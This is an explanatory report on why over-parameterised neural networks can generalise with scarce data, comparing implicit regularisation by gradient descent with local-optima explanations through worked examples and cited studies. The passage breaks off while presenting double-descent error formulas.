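# Does over-parameterisation help generalisation when data are scarce? Implicit regularisation and local optima as explanations

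## The question and the two explanations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Generalisation is how well the trained network predicts examples outside that set. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which statistics textbooks advise against. A more flexible model has less bias (error from being too simple) but more variance (sensitivity to which examples it was trained on), so past some size it should overfit, meaning that it fits the training examples but predicts new ones poorly. Yet large networks often predict well. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), a review of learning from the standpoint of statistical physics, describes this success as entirely unforeseen on the textbook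 view.

Over-parameterised networks have a mixed record when data are scarce. Bassetti, Pospíšil and colleagues (2025) write in *An Entropy-Optimal Path to Humble AI* that networks tend to memorise their training data when examples are few or have many features. Two explanations address why networks succeed in some cases and fail in others. The first is that they succeed because gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to reach simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation, as opposed to explicit regularisation, in which someone deliberately adds a penalty or constraint. The second is that networks fail because the training problem can have many local optima, where gradient descent stops short of the best solution.

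### Loss, fit and minima

Training needs a loss function, a rule that turns the difference between a prediction and the right answer into a penalty. With squared loss, a prediction of 3 where the answer is 5 costs (3 − 5)² = 4. The training loss is the average penalty over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) for the prediction on example i, yᵢ for the correct answer and ℓ for the penalty. Test error is the average error on examples not used in training. A spam filter that mislabels 2 of 100 training messages and 15 of 100 new ones has a training error of 2 per cent, a test error of 15 per cent and a generalisation gap of 13 points.

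Gradient descent starts from initial parameters θ, usually random, and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss L fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where the learning rate α sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, noise included. A straight line has two coefficients and can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions. If we add a squared term, infinitely many curves pass through the same two points, and any two of those curves disagree everywhere else. Such a model is over-parameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. It need not have more parameters than examples. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur,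 Tomioka and Srebro (2014) found that a network with 32 hidden units and, by their formula, 3,520 weights could correctly classify all 50,000 of its training images of handwritten digits.

A minimisation problem is convex if, between any two parameter settings, the loss never rises above the straight line that joins their two losses. In a convex problem, every local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, is also a global minimum, a setting that no other beats. The loss (w − 3)² is convex, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to its minimum at w = 3 from any start. The loss w⁴ − 4w² + w + 6 is non-convex. It has a global minimum near w = −1.47, where the loss is about 0.56, and another local minimum near w = 1.35, where the loss is about 3.38. Gradient descent that starts at w = 2 and takes small steps converges to the second minimum, where the loss is about six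 times as high as at the global minimum.

A network's loss is non-convex because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs u·v·x and is trained on one example with x = 1 and y = 1, so that the loss is (uv − 1)². Setting (u, v) to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) fits the example perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. This loss still has no bad local minimum, since it falls in some directions from (0, 0). Non-convexity makes poor local minima possible but does not guarantee them.

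### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the experiment that gave the puzzle its modern form. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, with the same learning-rate schedule and no retuning. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising the training set.

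| Network (no explicit regularisation) | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All three networks also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error climbed steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of false labels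 grew. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on more than a million randomly labelled images.

These results show that large networks can represent more than simple patterns, so limited capacity does not explain why they generalise. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network effectively limited to simple functions would have a high training error on random labels, but the error was close to zero. Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either. Removing both random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent, and some networks could fit random labels even with such regularisers switched on. The architecture clearly matters, since the fully connected network fitted the true labels as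 completely as Inception did but got half the test images wrong.

Networks that can memorise CIFAR10 can easily memorise smaller datasets too. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d features, which is 110 parameters for 50 examples with ten features. Almost any network in ordinary use can therefore fit a dataset of that size in many ways, only some of which predict well on new data.

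### The case for each explanation

The implicit-regularisation account starts from the fact that many different networks can fit the same training data. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and no explicit penalty, and found that test error kept falling as they added units beyond the number that already gave zero training error. They reasoned that the vast majority of a large network's global minima "would horribly overfit", so the optimisation must be leading to an unusually simple one, though they did not know which notion of simplicity was involved. In the current version of the idea, according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey of sparse recovery and its links to deep learning, the algorithm and its settings, such as the initial weights, strongly influence which network training reaches when infinitely many fit the data. Rigorous analysis covers mostly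 simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks, which differ a good deal from the networks practitioners train, according to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). Adding parameters also does not always help, since test error can rise to a peak near the point where the network just fits the training data before falling again, a pattern known as double descent.

The local-optima account comes from several research groups, which do not all make the same claim. The oldest part draws on practical experience. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the relatively small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, which helped to turn the field towards methods with convex losses. Later work keeps the network but changes the training problem. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020)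 showed SGD stuck at local minima when a network had few units, and Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, rewrote the training of two-layer networks, with weight decay, as a convex problem with the same optimal value. With the convex version, the initial weights, batch size and step size no longer affect the final model, and a solver can certify that no better solution exists.

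Entropic learning, a family of compact methods that Bassetti and colleagues extend, is sometimes counted in support of the local-optima explanation, but they do not attribute overfitting to local minima. They object that gradient descent moves towards a minimum that may be only local and needs careful tuning, and they separately observe that networks overfit when data are limited. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *On a scalable entropic breaching of the overfitting barrier in machine learning* (2020), acknowledges that deep learning is less sensitive to overfitting than other methods because of implicit regularisation.

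Choromanska and colleagues argued against searching for a global optimum. In their view, most local minima in large networks give similar test results, poor ones rapidly become less likely as the network grows, and the global minimum of the training loss often overfits. Their theory treats the network as a physical system called a spin glass. It relies on assumptions they call possibly unrealistic, but real networks behaved similarly in their simulations.

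### Failing to fit and fitting badly

"Local optima cause overfitting" can mean that local optima raise training error or that they widen the generalisation gap. Test error is the sum of the two. *Non-Convex Optimizations for Machine Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2023) treats them as distinct problems, since reaching a small training error is an optimisation problem and does not by itself make the gap small.

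One explanation is that gradient descent stops at a poor local minimum before it has fitted the data, so both training and test error are high. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives a constructed example in which SGD very probably ends in a local minimum if the network is small enough and very probably reaches a global one if it is large enough. This failure is underfitting, which adding parameters can remedy. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, report the common belief that bad local minima are rare in very large networks and that saddle points (flat spots from which some directions still lead down) become the main obstacle there.

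The other explanation is that gradient descent fits every training example but arrives at a parameter setting that predicts badly on new data. Training error is then zero, and the test error consists entirely of the gap between the two. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such settings by training image classifiers first on random labels and then on the correct ones. The networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but their test accuracy was up to 40 per cent lower than after an ordinary start. Settings that fit all the data are global minima of the training error, so a guarantee of global optimality does not exclude the bad ones. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017), which also had to add misleading data to find such minima, reports that normal training rarely produces them.

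The two explanations imply opposite training errors, so an experimenter can tell them apart by reporting training error along with test error. This check is harder to interpret when the objective adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, because gradient descent can stop at a setting that fits the data perfectly but has a larger penalty than necessary. Finding the global minimum of the combined objective may then improve predictions, but some of the improvement is due to the penalty.

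In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) make the same distinction. They conjecture that over-parameterisation makes a near-perfect fit easy to find, and that implicit regularisation determines whether the fit generalises. They use "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting noisy data too closely whether or not prediction suffers, and so can speak of "benign overfitting". In this report, a model that interpolates and still predicts well has not overfitted.

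### Convexity and size are separate properties

Writers who recommend a convex model often also recommend a small one, but a model can have either property without the other. The parameter counts below are for a task with ten input features and a yes-or-no answer.

| | Few parameters | Very many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Convex training problem** | Logistic regression: 11 parameters | Kernel methods: in effect a linear model on a very large, sometimes infinite, set of features |
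| **Non-convex training problem** | Narrow network, 3 hidden units: 37 parameters | Wide network, 1,000 hidden units: 12,001 parameters |

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A kernel method predicts from the similarity between a new example and each training example, which amounts to fitting a linear model on a much longer list of features computed from the original ones. If logistic regression beats a wide network on a small dataset, we can't tell whether convexity or size made the difference, because the two models differ in both. Comparing logistic regression with a kernel method comes closer to isolating size, because both are convex.

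Ergen and Pilanci reformulate a network exactly as a convex problem, but the problem is very large because it needs a block of variables for every pattern of "on" and "off" that a single hidden unit can produce across the training set. By their formula, 50 examples with ten features allow up to about 5.2 billion patterns, so they sample patterns in practice. The solution to the full problem may use only a few of them. Extreme width can also make training a convex problem. Under a standard scaling of the weights, as Lavie and colleagues explain, training an infinitely wide network becomes equivalent to a kernel method with a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel.

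### How small is small data

"Small data" has no agreed meaning. *On a scalable entropic breaching of the overfitting barrier in machine learning* uses the term when there are fewer examples than features, and *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) similarly refers to a low-data regime when examples do not outnumber features. By that standard, the 2,000-image training sets on which Neyshabur and colleagues repeated their experiments were not small, because they had reduced each image to 100 pixels. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) used training sets that were small by this standard, with 16 images of 784 pixels each. Their networks, trained by SGD from standard initial weights, still averaged 96.3 per cent accuracy on test images. However, the task was to tell a handwritten 0 from a 7, which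 is easy, and the same networks might have learned very little from 16 examples of a harder distinction.

The number of parameters matters as much as the number of examples. In one of Ergen and Pilanci's experiments, SGD did worse than the convex solver on both training and test data when predicting the next value of a heartbeat recording from the previous three. This is evidence that SGD can fail to find the best fit, but the network had far fewer parameters than examples. It had 50 hidden units, and so about 200 weights, while the dataset had 2,393 examples, or about 800 for each of its three features.

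## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit

Neyshabur and colleagues arrived at implicit regularisation by analogy with a one-hidden-layer network whose hidden units only add up their weighted inputs. Such a network amounts to a product of two matrices, and researchers had already succeeded with models of this kind by limiting the total size of the weights instead of the number of units. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that training might keep an ordinary network's weights small in a similar way, with no penalty in the loss. More units could then help, because a function that needs large weights in a small network may need only small ones in a large network. In one test, they relabelled sets of 2,000 images with the outputs of a small trained network and then randomised 5 per cent of the labels. Test error still fell as they added units beyond the number needed to fit every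 training label.

Later work identifies exactly which measure of size training keeps small in a few simple models, of which linear regression is the easiest.

### The smallest weights that fit

Linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the features. Suppose there is one training example, with features (1, 2) and the answer 5. The weights w₁ and w₂ fit this example if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it, including (1, 2), (2.6, 1.2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0).

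The squared loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

The bracket is a single number, the error, so every gradient is a multiple of the example's features, (1, 2). At (0, 0) the gradient is (−10, −20), and with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The next two steps move them to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (1, 2). Because w₂ is always twice w₁, gradient descent from zero cannot reach (5, 0).

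Gradient descent can reach a different solution if it starts from different weights. From (2, 0), the weights move in the same direction as before, to (2 + c, 2c), and fit the training example when c = 0.6, at (2.6, 1.2). Some other starts, such as (4, −2), lead to (5, 0). The solutions (1, 2), (2.6, 1.2) and (5, 0) all predict 5 for the training example, but for a new example with features (1, 0) they predict 1, 2.6 and 5 respectively.

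The starting weights matter because training never changes the weights in directions that the data do not cover. The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input (1, 2), so a model that starts with weights (2, 0) predicts 4 for an input of (2, −1) both before and after training. With 50 examples of 784 features each, the weights keep their initial values along at least 734 independent directions. When data are scarce, the starting weights therefore determine a large part of what the model predicts.

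The general argument has the same steps. Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the answers in a vector y. For the loss ½‖Xw − y‖², the gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), a sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors. Weights that start at zero therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other fitting solution w′ equals w + v, where Xv = 0. The difference v is perpendicular to every training input, and so to w, which gives

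‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

So w has the smallest sum of squared weights, and therefore the smallest norm, of all the solutions that fit. It equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is (1, 2) in the example.

The argument requires that no training input is a combination of the others and that the step is small enough. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) gives a sufficient limit of 1/‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. It also shows that, from any starting point, gradient descent reaches the nearest solution that fits. Starting from (2, 0), gradient descent therefore reaches (2.6, 1.2), which is 1.34 away, rather than (1, 2), which is 2.24 away. The solution with the smallest weights can still predict badly, particularly when the numbers of features and examples are close.

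### The same functions with different weights

Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution because of the direction of its steps, and another algorithm can reach a different solution. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) gives coordinate descent as an example. If coordinate descent starts at (0, 0) and changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, it changes only w₂ and stops at (0, 2.5).

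Rewriting the model has a similar effect. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, replaced each weight wᵢ with aᵢ² − bᵢ² and trained a and b. The model can still represent exactly the same linear functions. They set every a and b to the same starting value α, so that the model initially predicts zero, and considered gradient descent with extremely small steps. If it fits the data, they proved, it reaches the fitting solution that minimises

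Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q grows like z², so a large α gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q grows almost in proportion to |z|, so a tiny α gives the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such solutions tend to be sparse, with many weights equal to zero. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the formula gives the following results.

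| Training | Solution | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary weights from (2, 0) | (2.6, 1.2) | 8.20 | 3.80 |
| Squared weights, α = 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 5.01 | 2.96 |
| Squared weights, α = 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 5.89 | 2.58 |
| Squared weights, α close to 0 | (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.50 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the smallest sum of squares, but their guarantee for the sparse limit, which has the smallest sum of absolute values, needs an exponentially small α. They suggest this is why experiments rarely show the sparse limit clearly.

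### Maximum margin in classification

When some weights classify every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable and logistic regression has no finite best solution. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts. Small datasets are often separable. If there are at least as many features as examples, and no example is a linear combination of the others, some weights separate the data whatever the labels are.

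*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the maximum margin, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. This is again a smallest-weights solution, because it has the direction of the smallest w that gives every example a score of at least 1. The score is the weighted sum, with its sign reversed for negative examples.

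The mechanism depends on the shape of the loss. For a confident, correct prediction with score s, the logistic loss is close to e^(−s), and the example's gradient is scaled by about the same factor. Take two positive examples, (1, 2) and (10, 5). The smallest weights that give both a score of at least 1 are (0.2, 0.4), which give scores of 1 and 4 and factors of 0.37 and 0.018. If the weights grow in that direction until the scores are 5 and 20, the second factor is about three million times smaller than the first. The second example then has almost no effect on the weights, so their direction tends towards (1, 2), the example closest to the decision boundary.

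The theorem holds for any separable dataset, any starting weights and any step size below a limit set by the data, provided that the loss is smooth and has an exponential tail, like the logistic loss. Convergence is very slow, however. For almost every dataset, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss roughly a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after a model has fitted every training label. They also note that switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes which solution training favours.

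In logistic regression, the starting weights do not affect the direction that the weights eventually approach, but real training runs are finite. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) examines this problem in a model built from products of weights. Endless training would erase the effect of even very large starting weights in this model, but the result of a finite run depends on both their scale and the length of training. For deeper networks, *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, reports that Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. On standard image datasets, Lyu and Li observed that margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

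### Low rank in matrix factorisation

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns that make it up. A table of film ratings has rank 1 if every viewer's row is a multiple of a single list of film scores, and rank 2 if every row is a weighted sum of two such lists. Matrix completion means filling in a table from a few known entries, which serve as the training examples.

If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, the unknown entries stay at zero because they do not affect the loss. The result fits the known entries perfectly but is useless for predicting the unknown ones. If the model instead writes the table as a product of two matrices, each weight affects a whole row or column, so fitting the known entries also changes the unknown ones.

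Gunasekar and colleagues tested this idea on a hidden 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2. The training data were 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the entries. They factorised the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, with U 50 × 50, which put no limit on its rank. Gradient descent on U, with small steps and a start near zero, fitted the measurements and reconstructed the hidden matrix well. Gradient descent directly on the matrix's entries also fitted the measurements but did not recover the hidden matrix.

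The solutions from the factorised model had a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent components. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the initial values and step size shrink towards zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. They proved this for a special class of measurements. They also tried far fewer measurements, 25 for a matrix of rank 2. The nuclear norm was still low, but the bias could not make up for the missing data because 25 measurements are too few to determine the matrix.

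Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain why a small start leads to low rank. In the simplest case, where training uses every entry, a component with final strength μ starts at a small value α and has strength

s(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

at time t. Strong components grow much faster than weak ones. Suppose the matrix has components of strength 4 and 1 and that α is one millionth. At t = 4 the strong component has reached 4.00 and the weak one only 0.003, so the model is almost exactly of rank 1. If α is 0.1 instead, the weak component has already reached 0.27 by the time the strong one passes 3, and the two phases overlap.

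When some entries are missing, this ordering affects the final answer. Li and colleagues give theoretical evidence that gradient descent from extremely small initial values matches a greedy procedure that fits the data with a rank-1 matrix, allows rank 2 only if rank 1 is not enough, and keeps raising the rank until the data fit. Their analysis also produced a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

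Depth strengthens the bias towards low rank. In experiments in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), products of more matrices completed low-rank tables more accurately when few entries were known. Li and colleagues found that with three or more matrices this bias depends much less on tiny initial weights, so it is more likely to appear at ordinary scales. But these results concern linear models, and none of the results Bartlett and colleagues survey shows that depth helps generalisation.

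### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The results so far concern models that represent linear functions. For a nonlinear network, the nearest equivalent of linear regression is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ,

where the sum runs over all the parameters. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the prediction for x. In linear regression the derivatives are just the features, so the kernel never changes. In a network it generally changes as the weights move.

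A network with two weights that outputs u·v·x shows the difference between lazy training and rich training, also called feature learning. Its kernel is (u² + v²)·x·x′. Suppose that fitting the data requires uv = 1 and that training takes very small steps. From (10, 0), the weights move to about (10.0005, 0.1), and u² + v² goes from 100 to 100.02. This training is lazy because the weights barely move relative to their size. From (0.1, 0), they move to about (1, 1), and u² + v² rises 200-fold, from 0.01 to 2, so this training is rich.

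Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, random starting weights and a scaling that divides each layer's input by the square root of its width. Each hidden unit changes only slightly, but together the changes are enough to fit the data. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves the corresponding result for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. When such a network is wide enough and starts with outputs near zero, full training gives the same predictions as kernel regression.

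With a fixed kernel, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its derivatives at the starting weights, so the minimum-norm argument still applies. Among the functions that fit, gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting function, where the measure of distance depends on the kernel. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a looser version for finite nonlinear models. If the derivatives are well behaved around the starting weights, gradient descent fits every example and ends at weights whose distance from the start is within a constant factor of the shortest possible. The region where the derivatives must be well behaved grows with the square root of the number of examples, so the condition is easier to meet when data are scarce.

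*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes lazy training to an implicit choice of scale more than to over-parameterisation, and finds that almost any model can train lazily if its scale is large and its initial output is close to zero. However, in the products of weights that Woodworth and colleagues studied, making the model k times as wide has the same effect as starting with weights √k times as large. Adding units without shrinking the starting weights can therefore move a model away from sparse or low-rank solutions. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that some infinite-width limits are not lazy and can perform better.

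Lavie and colleagues write that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Zhao (2026) likewise warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network fits its data without explaining how it learns features.

### What step size and mini-batch noise add

In linear regression, neither the step size nor the choice of mini-batches affects the final solution, as long as training converges to a perfect fit. Every mini-batch gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so stochastic gradient descent reaches the same solution as full-batch gradient descent. In non-convex problems, the step size and the choice of mini-batches can both affect the solution.

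A large step size can prevent gradient descent from settling at some solutions. For the loss (uv − 1)², the curvature at a fitting solution is 2(u² + v²), and gradient descent can settle there only if the step size is below 1/(u² + v²). This limit is about 0.01 at (u, v) = (10, 0.1) and 0.5 at (1, 1), so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the second solution but not the first. Many researchers believe that flat minima, where the loss curves gently, generalise better. The weakness of this idea is that both solutions here compute the same function, although the curvature at the first is 50 times that at the second.

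Another line of theory treats the effect as a hidden penalty. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports evidence that SGD with a small but finite step approximately minimises the training loss plus a penalty on large mini-batch gradients, with a strength proportional to the step size. In its example, the only photographs with snowy backgrounds show Siberian huskies, so a network may learn to associate snow with dogs. Mini-batches without such a photograph do not reinforce the association, and with a large enough step each one moves the weights away from it.

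Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a formula for the part of the penalty that comes from mini-batch noise, which they take from earlier work. For N examples and batches of size B that do not repeat examples, it is

(N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ/B,

where Γ is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the average gradient. With 100 examples, the factor in front of Γ is 0.091 for batches of 10, 0.010 for batches of 50 and zero for the full set. With squared loss, every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, and so is Γ. The penalty therefore cannot separate one exact fit from another, but it can change the path that training takes and so where it ends.

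Lan and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a small artificial problem. They built each training loss by averaging 30 functions of two variables, drawn with replacement from a pool of 30 to imitate the chance involved in sampling a training set. They compared full-batch gradient descent, SGD, and gradient descent with added random noise unrelated to the data, using the same starting points and settings. Over 100 runs, SGD had an average test loss of 5.33, while the other two averaged about 11 and 14. In their illustrated example, the training loss had a minimum that generalised poorly but was deeper and wider than the one that generalised well. SGD converged to the better minimum, where the gradients of the individual functions differed less. This is evidence that the particular kind of noise mini-batches produce, rather than flatness, explains the result. However, the model had only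 two parameters, so the experiment does not show how noise selects among the exact fits of a large network.

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 images with several batch sizes and random seeds. Test accuracy was 85.52 per cent with batches of 32 and 83.27 per cent with batches of 2,048. In a paired comparison, the loss curved 11.8 times as sharply at the large-batch solution, which generalised worse by 1.61 percentage points. Johannsen increased the step size along with the batch size, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results suggest that together they change test accuracy by a couple of percentage points on this task, which is small compared with the gap between a network that generalises and one that has memorised random labels.

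Adam has similar effects. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gradient penalty even in full-batch Adam, and argues that more mini-batch noise changes which Adam settings are best.

### Objections and replies

The results above use a different measure of simplicity for almost every model. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved that for some problems no norm describes which solution gradient descent chooses. The example is a 2 × 2 table whose top-right and bottom-left entries are 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0. The top-left entry, a, is unknown. The usual matrix norms, including the nuclear norm, are smallest when a = 0. When a factorised model starts near zero, however, gradient descent drives a towards infinity with probability of at least one half, and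 every norm grows as well.

Razin and Cohen reply that rank may be the better measure. When a = 0, the table's two singular values are both 1. When a = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table is close to rank 1, and it gets closer as a grows. They found a similar tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network. For most networks in use, though, researchers have no agreed definition of rank. Razin and Cohen also stress that implicit regularisation comes from the optimiser together with the model, so there may be no single measure that works for all networks.

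A simple solution helps only if the target function is simple in the same way. Woodworth and colleagues considered a target that depends on r of d features. The number of examples that suffices to generalise grows like r·log d if the initial weights are tiny, and like d if they are large. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but with 35 examples the one with large initial weights does not generalise.

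The units of measurement can also affect which solution gradient descent reaches. If someone records the second feature of the example (1, 2) in units ten times as large, the example becomes (1, 0.2). Gradient descent from zero then reaches weights of about (4.81, 0.96), and the first feature accounts for 4.81 of the predicted 5, up from 1. Lavie and colleagues describe the same effect when fitting curves with polynomials. Features with larger values need smaller weights, so minimum-norm solutions rely on them more. With one standard set of polynomials, these are the smoother, low-degree features, so the fit is good if the true curve is smooth. They reply to the general worry about unsuitable features that the kernel adapts to the target in rich training, which can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs when its initial features suit the task badly.

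Some evidence suggests that noisy gradients are unnecessary. Neyshabur and colleagues also trained their networks with conjugate gradient descent on the full training set, which has no mini-batch noise, and saw almost identical behaviour. The theorems on minimum norm, maximum margin and low rank do not need noise either. Noise may still add to a bias that is already there, which would fit the modest differences between batch sizes in Johannsen's results. Johannsen's full-batch run does not settle whether noise is needed, because it reached only 36.7 per cent training accuracy and so never fitted the data. A more drastic test is to abandon gradient descent and draw weights at random until they fit the data, which researchers have tried on matrix factorisation as well as on networks.

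For complex networks, where no theorem applies, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* proposes measuring the bias. The method treats the trained weights as if they minimised the training loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty is the negative of the gradient of the loss, which can be computed. The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added on purpose, as well as the known effect of stopping gradient descent early, which acts like a penalty on squared weights. It can only estimate a penalty of a form the researcher proposes, and a close match does not prove that training with that penalty would give the same network.

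## What extra parameters do to test error when examples are few

Gradient descent from zero gives linear regression the smallest weights that fit the data, but these can still be very large. Their size depends on the ratio of features to examples, and test error follows a similar pattern. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) plotted test error against model size for several kinds of model and named the curve double descent. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls as the model grows further, often below its earlier minimum.

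The curve was clearest in random-feature models, which pass the input through fixed, randomly chosen functions and train only a weighted sum of the results. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the peak came at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new images. Belkin and colleagues used a one-dimensional example to show why test error falls again. They drew two curves through the same ten points, one with 40 random features and the other with 4,000. The second curve looked smoother, and the norm of its weights, rescaled for the number of features, was 159, compared with 695 for the first. A larger model has more ways to fit the points, so the smallest weights that fit them can be smaller.

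Researchers observed double descent before it had a name. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before the work of Belkin and colleagues, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites precursors from 1989 onwards.

### The variance of a minimum-norm fit

Suppose a model has one feature and one training example. The true weight is 1, the feature's value is 0.1, and noise adds 0.5 to the answer, making it 0.6. The only weight that fits is 6, because dividing by a small feature value magnifies the noise. Suppose we add a second feature, unrelated to the answer, whose value here is 1. The smallest weights that fit are now about (0.06, 0.59), and their squared distance from the true weights, (1, 0), is 1.24, down from 25. The extra feature reduces variance but introduces bias by shrinking the useful feature's weight to 0.06, when it should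 be 1.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated both effects for large random datasets. In their simplest case, each of n examples has d independent features of equal variance. The answer is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise of variance σ², and r² is the sum of the squared true weights. Let γ = d/n. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the excess error, which is the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free answer, approaches

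σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

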